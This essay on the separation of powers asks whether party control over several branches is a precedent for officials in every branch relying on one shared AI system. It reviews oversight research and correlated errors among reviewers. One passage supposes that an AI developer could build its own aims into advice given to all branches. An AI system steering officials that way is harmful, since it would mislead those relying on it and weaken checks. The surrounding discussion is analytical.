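# One Party Across Separate Branches as a Precedent for Branches That Share One AI System

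## What does it mean for branches to be separate on paper but united in practice?

The separation of powers divides a government's work among three branches so that no single person or body does all of it. A legislature makes the laws, an executive carries them out, and courts decide disputes about what the laws require. A well-known weakness of this arrangement is that one organisation can direct all three branches even when the constitution gives them to different people. Political parties have done this many times, loosely in democracies where one party wins every elected branch, and tightly in communist states where no other party may govern. Officials in all three branches might now come to rely on the same artificial intelligence (AI) system to learn what is in a bill, a budget or a case file. Whether the history of party control is any guide to that situation depends first on what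 separation is supposed to achieve.

### Branches and checks

The United States is the usual example, partly because the people who designed its constitution debated it in print. Article I gives the legislative power to Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate. Article II gives the executive power to a president who serves a four-year term. Article III gives the judicial power to the Supreme Court and lower courts, whose judges keep their posts during "good Behaviour", which in practice usually means for life. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025) that "the" separation of powers is really six prohibitions, two for each branch. Congress, for example, may not execute the laws or judge cases. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the American design, contrasts the real constitution with the strictest version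 of separation, in which each branch also has its own staff and nobody serves in two branches.

Rules of this kind settle who does what, but they do not by themselves let one public body stop another. That requires checks, which are powers to block, expose or undo what another body does. The president can veto a bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. The House can impeach a president, whom the Senate then tries. An auditor who publishes a report on wasted money is also using a check, one that exposes without blocking. Waldron, in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, complains that writers often fail to distinguish the case for separation from the case for checks. The distinction matters here because checking may stop when one party controls every branch, even if the branches still obey all six of Sunstein's prohibitions, so that no legislator sits as a judge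 and no judge commands the police.

Checks protect people by requiring more officials to agree before the state can act. Sunstein notes that when Congress makes something a crime, prosecutors in the executive branch still have to decide whether to charge anyone, so a citizen faces punishment only if both layers agree. Sunstein also warns that the public might be better off without the second layer where it is lazy or corrupt. A missing check is therefore a loss only to the extent that it would have stopped actions worth stopping.

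### Means, motive and independent judgment

The American founders did not expect legal boundaries to hold on their own. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the new constitution, dismissed them as "parchment barriers" in *The Federalist 48*, one of the newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788 that argued for its adoption. He cited Virginia as proof. Virginia's constitution required the departments of government to be distinct and barred anyone from exercising the powers of more than one at a time. Yet Thomas Jefferson, who had governed the state, wrote that judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their continuance in office. He added that the legislature had taken to deciding matters that belonged in court, and that its direction of the executive was becoming "habitual and familiar". In Pennsylvania, an official council that reviewed the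 state's government in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had varied judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed.

Madison's remedy came five days later in *The Federalist 51*. Each department should have "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others or in setting their pay. Above all, the people who run each department need "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the rest. The means are legal powers, such as a veto, a vote or a right to demand documents. Madison relied on self-interest for the motive to use them. A senator who wants to be important will defend the importance of the Senate. The scheme doesn't depend on special virtue, but it does assume that officials' ambitions are tied to their office. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* reports that the law professors Daryl Levinson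 and Richard Pildes think political parties destroyed this assumption.

Independent judgment is a third requirement, which Madison does not list. A body with every power it needs and every reason to object can still let a fault through if it cannot see the fault. Independent judgment means that the body forms its own view of the facts and the law, without relying on the body it is checking or on a source that both depend on.

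Alexander Hamilton came close to the idea in *The Federalist 73*, where he defended the president's veto. Critics had objected that one man was unlikely to be wiser than an assembly. Hamilton answered that the case for the veto did not depend on the president being wiser. He argued that the more often people examine a measure, and the more their situations differ, the smaller the danger of errors that come from haste or a shared passion. He thought bad views were far less likely to infect every part of the government at the same moment and on the same subject than to mislead each part in turn. *The Federalist 62* similarly argues that the more the two chambers of Congress differ, the less likely they are to combine for a bad purpose.

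How much extra reviewers help depends on how much their errors differ. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault one time in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same fault with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one time in a thousand. If they always miss the same cases, the figure is one in ten, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Real reviewers fall somewhere between. Two judges, or two AI models, have correlated error when they are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Hamilton was in effect assuming that people in different situations would have little of it.

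Hamilton also saw that judgment can lose its independence without anybody giving an order. New York let its senior judges sit with the governor on a council that could veto bills. Hamilton preferred to keep judges out of the veto process, partly because a judge who had already given an opinion on a bill might carry that opinion into a later case about the law.

### Two ways for a spending order to get through

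In an invented case, a legislature votes money for repairing bridges, and the transport ministry uses some of it to order a new bridge, which the law does not allow. The order goes before a committee of the legislature, which can refuse it. An auditor then examines the accounts and can publish an adverse finding. Finally, a losing bidder sues, so a court can annul the contract, but the committee, the auditor and the court all let the order pass.

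One explanation is that everybody saw the problem but had no motive to object. The committee chair hoped to be a minister, the auditor was coming up for reappointment, and the judge owed a career to the party that ran the ministry. Each of them read the file, knew that a new bridge is not a repair, and could have objected, but kept quiet.

Suppose instead that the three are rivals, any of whom would enjoy embarrassing the ministry. Each of them asked the same AI system for a summary because the file is 900 pages long. Every summary listed the project under repairs, so all three missed the problem without anyone choosing to hide it.

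On paper the two stories are identical, with three approvals from three separate bodies, but they differ in how the truth might come out. If the officials stayed silent, at least three people know what happened, and any of them may talk after a quarrel or a lost election. Officials who were misled by the summary can't reveal the problem because they don't know about it. Replacing all three would not help either if their successors put the same file through the same system.

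Both versions of the story have formal separation, meaning different bodies with different legal powers and different officeholders. Neither has effective separation, in which the bodies reach their own judgments and sometimes act against each other. Even effectively separate bodies will often agree, since most spending orders are presumably lawful and three honest reviewers will approve them. A check can also work without being used. Hamilton observed that people often hold back when they expect obstruction from a source they cannot control. This makes effective separation hard to measure, since a court may rarely annul anything either because the other branches fear it or because it is unwilling to oppose them.

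Researchers have nonetheless tried to measure it for courts, and have found a large gap between law and practice. Hayo and Voigt (2024), in *Judicial Independence*, used worldwide data from 1950 to 2018 and found that courts are very often less independent in fact than in law. The gap tended to narrow with press freedom and democracy, and to widen with corruption. More surprisingly, Gutmann and Voigt, in *Judicial Independence in the EU*, found that citizens rated their courts as less independent in EU member states with more of the formal rules that experts usually recommend for protecting courts. This is a correlation, and it concerns citizens' perceptions, so it doesn't prove that protective rules do damage, but it does make the text of a constitution a poor guide to effective separation.

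### Kinds of party control

Government is unified when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of the legislature, and divided when a different party from the president's holds at least one chamber. The United States is about to move from unified to divided government. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that the Democrats took both chambers in the elections of 3 November, while the Republican Donald Trump remains president. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, gave the party at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 in the House. When the new members arrive in January 2027, Congress will have the same legal powers as it has now, but its majorities will have a different motive for using them. NPR called the start of Trump's second term "largely unrestrained" but now expects investigations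 from both chambers and a halt to the steady confirmation of his judges. These are forecasts, though few people in Washington doubt them.

Political scientists use the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. They count two veto players with identical preferences as one, because the second would never block a change that the first accepts.

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this absorption and extends it to players whose positions lie between those of others. If a left-wing party and a right-wing party must both agree to a change, giving a veto to a party midway between them makes no difference, because the middle party will also prefer any change that both of the others prefer to the present policy. If parties were perfectly disciplined, a single party holding the House, the Senate and the presidency would amount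 to one veto player. Tsebelis did not think American parties were that disciplined, and for 1993 and 1994, when the Democrats held all three institutions, he counted three veto players with similar positions. Parties can also divide branches that a constitution joins, as Stephen Gardbaum argues in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog. In a parliamentary system the executive depends on the legislature's majority, but if that majority is a coalition, each party it needs can block the others.

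Counting veto players accounts for what each body wants but not for how it judges a proposal's effects. In the model, the players already know what a proposal would do and decide only whether they prefer it to the present policy. Two bodies therefore count separately only if their aims differ, even though bodies with opposite aims may have read the same mistaken summary, and one of two bodies with the same aims might have caught the other's mistake.

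A dominant party is one that wins contested elections for so long that it staffs most public bodies. Opposition is legal and the votes may be honest, but after a few decades most senior judges, auditors and civil servants owe their appointments to the party. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, counted such systems as having a single veto player.

In a party-state, the organs of government are legally distinct, but one ruling party directs them, and voters have no lawful way to remove it. China, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam are examples, and China's constitution calls the Communist Party's leadership the defining feature of the country's socialism. The party keeps a nomenklatura, a list of posts that only it may fill. It also maintains party groups inside state bodies, whose members must carry out party decisions. These controls let the party direct the state without relying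 on officials happening to want the same things.

### One will and one source of judgment

Finally, a shared AI system is one AI model, or several that behave alike, on which officeholders in different branches rely for information, drafting or decisions. The definition includes several models because a court and a ministry could buy from different companies and still receive the same mistakes. Some officials already use AI models for such work. Officeholders can share a system without belonging to the same party or having a common ambition. Even a senator and a president who detest each other can consult the same model.

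Parties and shared AI systems therefore seem to undermine different requirements, the party by removing motive and the shared system by removing judgment, but their effects can overlap. Party members often get their facts from one another, so a party can limit what its officials see as well as what they are willing to say. An AI system's developer may have aims of its own and could build them into the advice that every branch receives. What does party control, the best-documented case of separate bodies with one directing will, teach about separate bodies with one source of judgment?

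## Why would a shared party end the rivalry between branches?

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (Harvard Law Review, June 2006), Levinson and Pildes argued against Madison that most elected officials have little reason to want their own branch to be powerful. Officials want to win elections and get the policies they favour, and they depend on a party for both. If one party holds the presidency and Congress, the people in the two branches may have little to fight about.

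### From branches to parties

A branch has no will of its own, though Madison hoped it would. The Senate is a hundred people, and it resists a president only if enough of them gain by resisting. Magill took the same view in 2001 in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law*, dismissing talk of branches with unitary interests as "fantasy". In one of Magill's examples, the Department of Agriculture in the executive branch and the agriculture committees in Congress all listen closely to farmers, and sometimes work together against other parts of their own branches.

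Madison saw that people do the resisting, and wrote that their interests must be connected with "the constitutional rights of the place". Levinson and Pildes object that he named no mechanism for connecting them. Older theories of government had such a mechanism. *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies* (2022) credits Aristotle with the idea that a mixture of rule by one person, by the few and by the many might be the most moderate kind of government. Where different classes hold different institutions, as lords and commoners did in the two chambers of the British Parliament, each class has an obvious reason to defend its own. The United States had no nobility to put in the Senate. A senator's pay doesn't rise when the Senate wins a dispute over treaties, and few voters would notice the win.

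Voters who turn against a president tend to punish the party's other candidates as well, so legislators from that party have a reason to protect the president. Suppose a Senate committee learns that a government department has wasted a billion dollars. The chair can hold public hearings, which would make the president less popular. A chair from the opposing party will probably want to hold them, but one from the president's party may prefer to telephone the department. The call might stop the waste, but the public would not hear about it.

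Levinson and Pildes concluded that the United States has at least two systems of separation of powers. Under divided government the branches compete roughly as Madison expected, because their leaders belong to rival parties, but under unified government they mostly cooperate. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) uses the term "situational constitutionalists" for the politicians this produces, who resist presidential power when the other party holds the presidency.

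Justice Robert Jackson had seen part of this in 1952. President Harry Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that party loyalties, "sometimes more binding than law", extend a president's control into other branches, and that a president can often win as a political leader what he cannot command under the Constitution.

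Lawyers cite Jackson's opinion more often for its scale of presidential power than for its remark about parties. On that scale, the president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an act and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. The remark about parties makes the scale harder to use, because approval from a Congress full of the president's allies is weaker evidence that anyone independent looked at the question. Truman's party held both chambers in 1952, and Congress neither approved the seizure nor stopped it. Jackson thought the seizure was inconsistent with several laws, including the Taft-Hartley Act, which a Republican Congress had passed over Truman's veto in 1947. That restraint, enacted under divided government, was still in force after Truman's party regained Congress.

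The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider observed that parties may "empty an office of its contents". The Electoral College is an example. Under the Constitution, its members choose the president, and the framers expected them to use their judgment. Once parties began to pledge electors to a candidate in advance, the office still existed, but the electors had nothing left to decide.

### How parties made the presidency independent

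Lowi (1997), in *President v. Congress*, argues that in the country's first decades there was hardly any rivalry between the branches for parties to end. The First Congress treated Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury secretary, as its own agent and ordered him to write the reports on public credit and manufacturing that set the national agenda. The Federalists controlled all three branches.

After 1800, presidents came to depend on Congress for their job. Members of Congress chose their party's presidential candidate at a meeting that critics called King Caucus, and if no candidate won a majority of the electors, the House of Representatives picked the president. Lowi calls this arrangement a fusion of powers on the British model. The House chose only two presidents this way, in 1801 and 1825, so control over nominations probably mattered more than the prospect of a House vote.

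Andrew Jackson's rise in the 1820s and 1830s ended the arrangement. National party conventions replaced the caucus, and pledged electors made it much less likely that the House would decide an election. Presidents now had popular support that did not depend on Congress. Levinson and Pildes likewise credit parties with creating the first independent presidency. Although the framers had distrusted parties, it was parties that made the presidency meet one of Madison's requirements, that the members of one department should have little say in appointing the members of another.

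Levinson and Pildes describe two systems, unified and divided government, and both have lasted for long stretches. One party won the presidency and both chambers in 22 of the 26 national elections between 1900 and 1952. Government was divided for 26 of the 32 years from 1969 to 2000. Lowi, writing near the end of that period, believed that the two parties had each settled into one branch and that the country had finally acquired the "Absolute Separation of Powers" its founders wanted. By 2003 the Republicans held the presidency and both chambers. Every president since then has had unified government and lost it at a midterm election, Donald Trump twice. How well the American branches check each other therefore depends on the period.

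### Why cohesion matters

A shared party label unites a president and legislators only if they want similar things or fear the same voters. In the mid-twentieth century, the Democrats included northern liberals and southern segregationists, and the southerners often voted with Republicans. A Democratic president could not count on much support from a Democratic Congress. After the civil rights laws of the 1960s, conservative white southerners gradually moved to the Republicans, and each party became more uniform. Levinson and Pildes make their claim about cohesive parties like these later ones.

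On the usual measures, the parties are further apart than ever. In Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026), Lesniewski and Kelly count how often a majority of one party in Congress votes against a majority of the other. This happened on 85.3% of recorded votes in 2025, up from the previous record of 74.6% in 2023. In the Senate, Republicans were unanimous on 429 of 616 such votes and Democrats on 416, compared with previous records of 160 and 364. Part of the increase comes from nominations, which accounted for 338 of the Republicans' 577 wins and are easier for a party to agree on than major legislation.

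Two parties can also be far apart without either being united. Party-line voting reached what was then a record in 2023, yet House Republicans were the least unified party bloc on legislation in more than four decades, according to Roll Call's *House GOP had lowest win rate on ‘party unity’ votes since 1982* (2024). The Democratic minority won nearly a third of the votes that divided the parties. In 2021, Democrats nominally controlled both chambers, but Mesa recalls that Joe Biden's Build Back Better plan, a large package of domestic spending, collapsed because Democrats fought one another over it.

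When government is divided, party cohesion strengthens the check on the president, because an opposition that cannot agree is a poor check. Balkinization's *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020) points out that disagreements among House Democrats delayed the first impeachment inquiry against Trump for many months and narrowed the charges. Because cohesion makes a party a weaker check on a president it supports and a stronger check on one it opposes, the difference between unified and divided government should be much larger today than in 1950, when neither party could hold its members together.

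### The case for unity

Many people who understood all this still thought unity was good. Woodrow Wilson, who was a political scientist before he was president, complained in *Congressional Government* (1885) that the American system divided power so finely that nobody could be held to account for its use. He compared the nation to a schoolmaster who cannot tell which boy to whip. If a bill fails and the House blames the Senate while the Senate blames the president, a voter doesn't know whom to remove. If one party controls the House, the Senate and the presidency, the voter knows which party is responsible.

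This became the doctrine of responsible party government. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association, chaired by Schattschneider, called for parties that offered distinct programmes and stayed united enough to carry them out. It wanted the losing party to act as an organised critic while the other governed. Wilson had been willing to go further. Lowi reports that as president he proposed removing the minority party's members from congressional committees, which would have excluded the people with the best reason to ask difficult questions.

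Lowi also blames long periods of divided government for national paralysis. A party that is sure of holding one branch, he argues, behaves like one of two firms that share a market. It avoids risks, and it comes to value its rival's survival because the rivalry keeps others out. He judges that the federal government had made almost no substantial new policy for 25 years, apart from trimming existing programmes. That is hard to reconcile with the Americans with Disabilities Act and the major expansion of the Clean Air Act, both enacted in 1990 by a Democratic Congress and a Republican president. Divided government does often slow lawmaking. But if it blocks bad laws as well as good ones, the delay is harmful overall only if losing the good laws matters more than avoiding the bad ones, and Lowi does not try to weigh the two.

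The argument about blame is the stronger one. It relies on voters to judge the whole record every few years, in place of a check that one branch applies to another, often before a decision takes effect. That can work very well for a recession or an unpopular tax, but less well for the wasted billion dollars, because voters can punish only what they find out about, and under unified government the committee chair would rather they didn't find out. Responsible party government therefore still needs someone with both a motive to expose faults and access to the files, as well as elections that the governing party can lose.

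Britain comes closest to what Wilson admired. The prime minister leads the majority in the House of Commons, ministers sit in Parliament, and the government must resign or face an election if the Commons withdraws its confidence. In his classic account of the constitution, the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot described a "nearly complete fusion" of executive and legislative powers, which he thought explained the system's efficiency. Few people expect the Commons as a body to stand up to the government, although governments must bargain with rebels in their own party. Most of the public rivalry is between the governing party and the opposition.

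Britain partly compensates for one-party control by giving the opposition a formal role. The leader of the opposition has an official position and a public salary, and by custom an opposition member chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending. A minority in Congress normally can't call a hearing or demand documents by itself, because Americans built their checks on the assumption that the majority in each chamber would want to use them. Levinson and Pildes suggested giving the opposition party stronger powers to fill this gap. Unified government in the United States can be as one-sided as government in Britain, with fewer arrangements to offset it.

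American party unity is also easier to break. A president's four-year term doesn't depend on passing a bill, so senators can defeat it without bringing down a government they support. A British legislator who votes against the government on a question of confidence may cause an election and lose their seat. Unity in a parliamentary system depends in turn on the voting method. Stephen Gardbaum's abstract on Election Law Blog extends the thesis to include how that method shapes the party system. Proportional representation usually leaves no party with a majority, which makes coalitions necessary. The British method often gives one party more than half the seats with well under half the votes.

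### Do officials ever defend their branch?

Researchers who use party cohesion to explain the result of a dispute between branches have to measure it separately, before the dispute. Otherwise, their explanation can fit any result. If Congress defies a president of its own party, or gets along with a president from the other party, they can say that the party was not cohesive enough.

Politicians' stated motives are little help in distinguishing loyalty to a branch from loyalty to a party. In 2016 an equally divided Supreme Court left in place a ruling that blocked President Barack Obama's immigration programme. Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, welcomed the result as a victory for Congress's constitutional powers. *Institutional Loyalties in Constitutional Law*, an article that tries to rescue part of Madison's theory, acknowledges that sceptics can reply that Ryan also led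 a party that opposed the programme, so he would have welcomed its defeat anyway. The useful cases are those in which the two loyalties conflict.

One such case arose in May 2006, a few weeks before the Levinson and Pildes article appeared. FBI agents investigating bribery searched the congressional office of William Jefferson, a Louisiana Democrat, on a Saturday night. Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and a bribery investigation of a Democrat stood to help them in an election year. Yet *F.B.I. Raid Divides G.O.P. Lawmakers and White House* describes anger among senior Republicans, and Speaker Dennis Hastert raised the matter with President George W. Bush in person. Hastert and the Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, then jointly demanded the return of the seized papers, a step Time called surprising.

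The confrontation was brief. JURIST's *Hastert, Frist cool constitutional confrontation with DOJ over office search* (2006) reports that Bush sealed the documents for 45 days and publicly urged calm, and that by the Friday after the search Hastert had dropped the demand and agreed to work out procedures with the Justice Department. Jefferson himself went to court, and in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the agents had violated the Constitution by reviewing his legislative papers.

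The episode shows that officials in a unified government can still defend their branch, and it suggests that they do so when a threat to the branch also affects them personally. Every member of Congress has an office that the FBI might search, so the branch's legal protection also protected each member. Madison wanted officials' personal interests to be tied to their branch's rights in this way, but they seldom were. When Congress loses some of its control over war or spending, no individual member suffers in the same way.

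The examples in *Institutional Loyalties in Constitutional Law* also support this point, although the article uses them to argue that loyalty to institutions still matters. They involve officials resisting a president from inside the executive, which is different from one branch checking another. In March 2004 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, was in intensive care when he refused to reauthorise a domestic surveillance programme that Bush's White House wanted, because he thought it was legally flawed. In 2011 two of Obama's own appointees told him that he needed permission from Congress to continue air strikes in Libya, and he rejected their advice. These officials took a risk by putting legal judgment ahead of their party's president, but they were defending the role of a department or its lawyers.

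The cases from Congress are fewer and older. The best is the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946, which cut the number of committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate so that each could supervise a definite part of the executive. Many members lost committee posts as a result. Democrats then held both chambers and the presidency, so Congress strengthened its supervision of a president from its own majority party, with support from both parties. The political scientist Eric Schickler, whose research the article draws on, found that an interest in strengthening Congress was behind at least nine of 42 congressional reforms between 1889 and 1990, usually as one motive among several. The Act fits Levinson and Pildes's argument fairly easily, since the parties of 1946 were loose coalitions. The article also concedes that loyalty to Congress has since faded.

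The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Parties, not Powers?* (2021) makes the more modest objection that the thesis treats politicians only as members of a party, when a senator is also a member of the Senate. This is surely right, but it leaves open how often the office influences a politician more than the party does. Magill had conceded that an official's position predicts opinions about the powers of the office. Most presidents take a broad view of executive power, and most members of Congress take a broad view of Congress's right to investigate. Magill doubted that these opinions change many results.

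Magill was also less worried than Levinson and Pildes about the absence of branch interests. In Magill's view, thousands of officials who answer to different constituencies and work in different ways are unlikely to combine to put power in a few hands, so the public is safe even without branches that defend their own interests. But this argument fails if something gives many of those officials the same reason to act together, as a cohesive party can.

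The objection does not affect another passage in Magill, which argues that if everyone were certain every branch would decide a question the same way, there would be little reason to care how power was divided among them. Magill's test applies equally whether the branches would agree because of a common party or because of a shared mistake.

Some scholars doubt that parties are Congress's main problem. Wald (2007) blames decades of decline in how Congress works, which have left it unable to stand up to an overbearing president even when it wants to. Elinson similarly finds that divided government has not produced a sustained defence of Congress's powers. On either view, a change of majority gives Congress a motive to resist the president but doesn't restore its strength, so divided government may also fall well short of Madison's hopes.

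Congress may have trouble defending its power partly because it has so many members. A president who wins a dispute over executive power can use the added power at once and doesn't have to share it, while each of the 535 members of Congress has only a small stake in the power of the whole. The legal scholar Devins observes that presidents of both parties consistently argue for more executive power because it helps them get the policies they want, while members of Congress have ample means to resist but little incentive to use them. When the same party holds both branches, the president therefore goes on claiming power, but the majority in Congress loses its best reason to object.

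## How much do checks weaken when one party holds the elected branches?

If members of the president's party have lost their best reason to object, Congress should investigate the executive branch less often when one party holds both. Investigations are a good test of this because a committee can start one without approval from the other chamber or the president, so the number depends largely on whether the majority wants them. Public hearings also leave a record that researchers can count. Political scientists have counted investigations as far back as 1791 and found fewer under unified government, though the drop is much bigger in some periods than in others.

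### Counting investigations

Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler tried to identify every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014. In an article for Good Authority, they report nearly 12,000 days of investigative hearings, or about 100 a year. Congress was consistently more willing to investigate a president from the other party, and the difference was larger when the parties were polarised. Between 1898 and 1936, and again after 1980, a president's allies in Congress usually ignored calls for a serious inquiry. From the late 1930s through the 1970s, when southern Democrats often sided with Republicans, Congress regularly investigated alleged misconduct even under unified government.

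Those middle decades are the most informative part of the record. Presidents and congressional majorities often shared a party label then too, yet inquiries continued, so the label alone does not stop them. Levinson and Pildes were therefore right to limit their argument to cohesive parties. However, the comparison covers only three eras, and the federal government grew enormously between the first and the last.

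David Parker and Matthew Dull recorded the number of congressional investigations from 1947 to 2004, how many days they lasted and how many pages they produced. According to LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond*, they found that investigations were more frequent and longer under divided government, but only in the House. The Senate may differ because senators serve six-year terms and depend less on their party's leaders. Parker and Dull also found that Congress starts fewer investigations when the president is popular.

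Counts over many years reflect differences between presidents as well as differences in party control. Richard Nixon, for example, faced a Democratic Congress throughout his presidency, but the Watergate scandal would probably have led to hearings in any Congress.

One way around this problem is to compare two chambers that face the same president at the same time. In 2019 and 2020, when Trump was president, Democrats held the House and Republicans held the Senate. The Lugar Center, a Washington policy institute that has classified nearly 20,000 hearings since 2009, gave nine House committees an A and seven Senate committees an F for those two years. It grades each committee against its own past record, so the House's tendency to hold more oversight hearings than the Senate can't explain the gap. Senate committees did spend hearing time on nominees, but both chambers had the same administration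 to investigate, and the members who did so energetically were mostly its opponents.

In *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, Lowande and Peck (2015) tested whether legislators investigate an opposing president to win votes. Until 1913, state legislatures chose senators. The 17th Amendment gave the choice to voters, who had always elected the House. If the motive is electoral, the amendment should have changed how senators behaved and left representatives much as they were. Lowande and Peck collected investigations of alleged wrongdoing or gross inefficiency from 1791 to 1926, and found that the amendment substantially increased the Senate's tendency to investigate an opposition president. The evidence after 1913 is limited, because senators faced a president from the other party in only one Congress between then and 1926 (1919 to 1921), when they also had world war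 spending to investigate. Comparing the Senate with the House helps separate the amendment's effect from the war's, since representatives had the same war to investigate.

The most detailed recent figures come from a Brookings Institution study, *How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023). Democrats held the House from 2019 to 2022, so the same party's majority oversaw first an opposing president, Donald Trump, and then its own, Joe Biden. Reynolds and Maehr counted 405 House hearings on the executive branch in the two divided years and 323 in the two unified ones, a fall of about a fifth. House committees held fewer hearings of every kind under Biden, so oversight's share fell only from 22% to 19%. Oversight letters fell much more. Committees sent about three times as many under Trump as under Biden, and their share of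 all committee letters fell from 63% to 32%.

The pandemic distorts both comparisons. An earlier report by Reynolds and Gode, *Divided Government, Disruptive President*, found that oversight hearings fell from 261 in 2019 to 144 in 2020, when members could not easily meet, while oversight letters rose from 541 to 780. The divided years therefore have unusually few hearings and unusually many letters. The average of about 160 hearings a year under Biden is nearly 40% below the 2019 total.

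Much of the oversight in 2021 was also about Trump. A special committee investigating the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021 accounted for more than 30% of the House's oversight letters that year, even though it published its first ones only in late August. Biden's own officials received fewer as a result. Agency officials made up 51% of the witnesses at oversight hearings under Biden, compared with 43% under Trump. One reason is that Biden's officials were more willing to appear, while several of Trump's had refused. Reynolds and Maehr suggest another reason, which is that a majority able to pass laws wants advice from the people who run the programmes.

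A drop of between a fifth and two-fifths in hearings is serious, but hundreds of hearings still took place. The number of hearings doesn't measure what members wanted to find out at them.

### Investigating the last president

MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, argue that Congress holds so many oversight hearings under unified government because committees use the first two years after their party gains control to review the previous president's decisions. In the 1980s, a Ronald Reagan appointee sharply reduced enforcement of equal employment laws, though the laws hadn't changed. Democrats in Congress could complain, but the agency answered to Reagan. After Bill Clinton put Democrats in charge of the agencies in 1993, a committee could use a hearing to press a willing agency to change course,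 which was easier than passing a law.

They tested the idea on hearings from 1947 to 2010, with one observation for each chamber in each year, 128 in all. Each chamber averaged about 292 days of oversight hearings a year. With other factors held constant, newly unified governments had about 85 more days a year than those that had been unified for longer. The increase under divided government was slightly larger, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The increase under newly unified government also depended on how long the other party had held the presidency. For the House, their model predicts about 450 hearing days a year after four years of an opposing president and more than 625 after twelve. After a single four-year term, the increase is not statistically significant.

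Unified government can weaken checks even though a newly unified Congress holds as many hearings as a divided one, because a hearing that helps the president's appointees undo a predecessor's policies does not restrain the president. MacDonald and McGrath interpret their finding similarly. Using hearings from 1999 to 2011, they found that committees in newly unified periods concentrated on agencies that already shared the majority's outlook, which suggests that members wanted to support the new administration. A count of hearings therefore probably understates how much unified government weakens checks, because it includes many that posed no threat to the people in office.

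More recent grades raise doubt about whether the burst still happens. In the Lugar Center's *Compare Committees Over Congresses*, ten of the 17 House committees earned an A or A- in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats had just regained the presidency after eight years of George W. Bush. In 2021 and 2022, after only four years of Trump, one House committee earned an A and ten got an F. Both results fit the theory. But in 2017 and 2018, only one House committee earned an A, even though Republicans had waited eight years to undo Barack Obama's policies. Committees now hold fewer hearings of all kinds, which lowers the later grades, and one Congress is not enough to refute a six-decade pattern. Still, a president's allies may now be reluctant to hold even friendly hearings.

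The House Oversight Committee, the chamber's main investigative body, received much lower grades under unified government. It got an F, a D and another F in the three unified Congresses between 2009 and 2022, and an A in three of the four divided ones.

### Do more laws pass?

Congress can also check a president by refusing to pass laws. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that major laws were almost as common under divided government as under unified government, which suggests that one-party control doesn't remove this check. Between 1946 and 1990, Congress passed an average of 12.8 major laws in each two-year term under unified government and 11.7 under divided government. Mayhew also found that highly publicised investigations were about equally common under both, a finding that Parker and Dull replied to in "Divided We Quarrel".

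Other critics objected that counting the laws Congress passed means little without also counting those it might have passed. Sarah Binder used newspaper editorials to list the issues that seemed to need action, and found that more of them went unresolved under divided government. George Edwards and colleagues examined important bills that failed and concluded that divided government made failure more likely. William Howell and colleagues separated landmark laws from lesser ones and estimated that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30%.

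The replies are persuasive, but they don't refute all of Mayhew's point. Even by Howell and colleagues' estimate, most landmark laws still get through a divided government, so rival parties evidently bargain as well as block. The majority also falls well short of getting whatever it wants under unified government.

One reason is that most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote by prolonging debate. Republicans had 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so they usually needed seven Democrats. Budget bills can pass by a simple majority under a special procedure, which Republicans used for their main law of 2025.

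Supermajority rules do much less to restrain a president who acts without Congress. Mediaite's *Congress Sets Records in 2025 for Longest Shutdown, Fewest Bills, Retirements* (2025), which relays an analysis by Paul Kane of the Washington Post, reports that Congress had passed only 38 bills by 22 December, a modern low for the first year of a new presidency. Trump had signed 224 executive orders in the same period, compared with 52 in 2017. To overturn an order by law, Congress would normally need enough votes to override a veto. The rules that make it hard for a unified government to legislate also make it hard to undo what the president does alone, so a low count of new laws is poor evidence that Congress is checking the president.

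### Rebels in the president's party

In the decades when Congress did investigate presidents of its own majority party, some of the fiercest inquiries came from factions within that party. Martin Dies and Howard Smith, both southern Democrats, led hostile investigations of agencies that Franklin Roosevelt's administration had set up, including the National Labor Relations Board. In the 1960s J. William Fulbright, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, questioned Lyndon Johnson's military interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. All three disagreed with their president about policy and led committees that could demand answers, and their party could not easily silence them.

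Personal ambition, like disagreement, can lead legislators to investigate their own party's administration. Lowande and Peck mention Harry Truman, a senator from President Roosevelt's party who gained a reputation for honesty and independence by investigating the administration's misuse of public money.

Elinson (2023) argues in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* that scholars who focus on conflict between parties have overlooked how much protection comes from conflict within them. In Elinson's view, partisanship is less a fixed loyalty than a product of rules that make it easy or hard for members to break with their party. Decisions about campaign finance and candidate selection therefore also affect the separation of powers.

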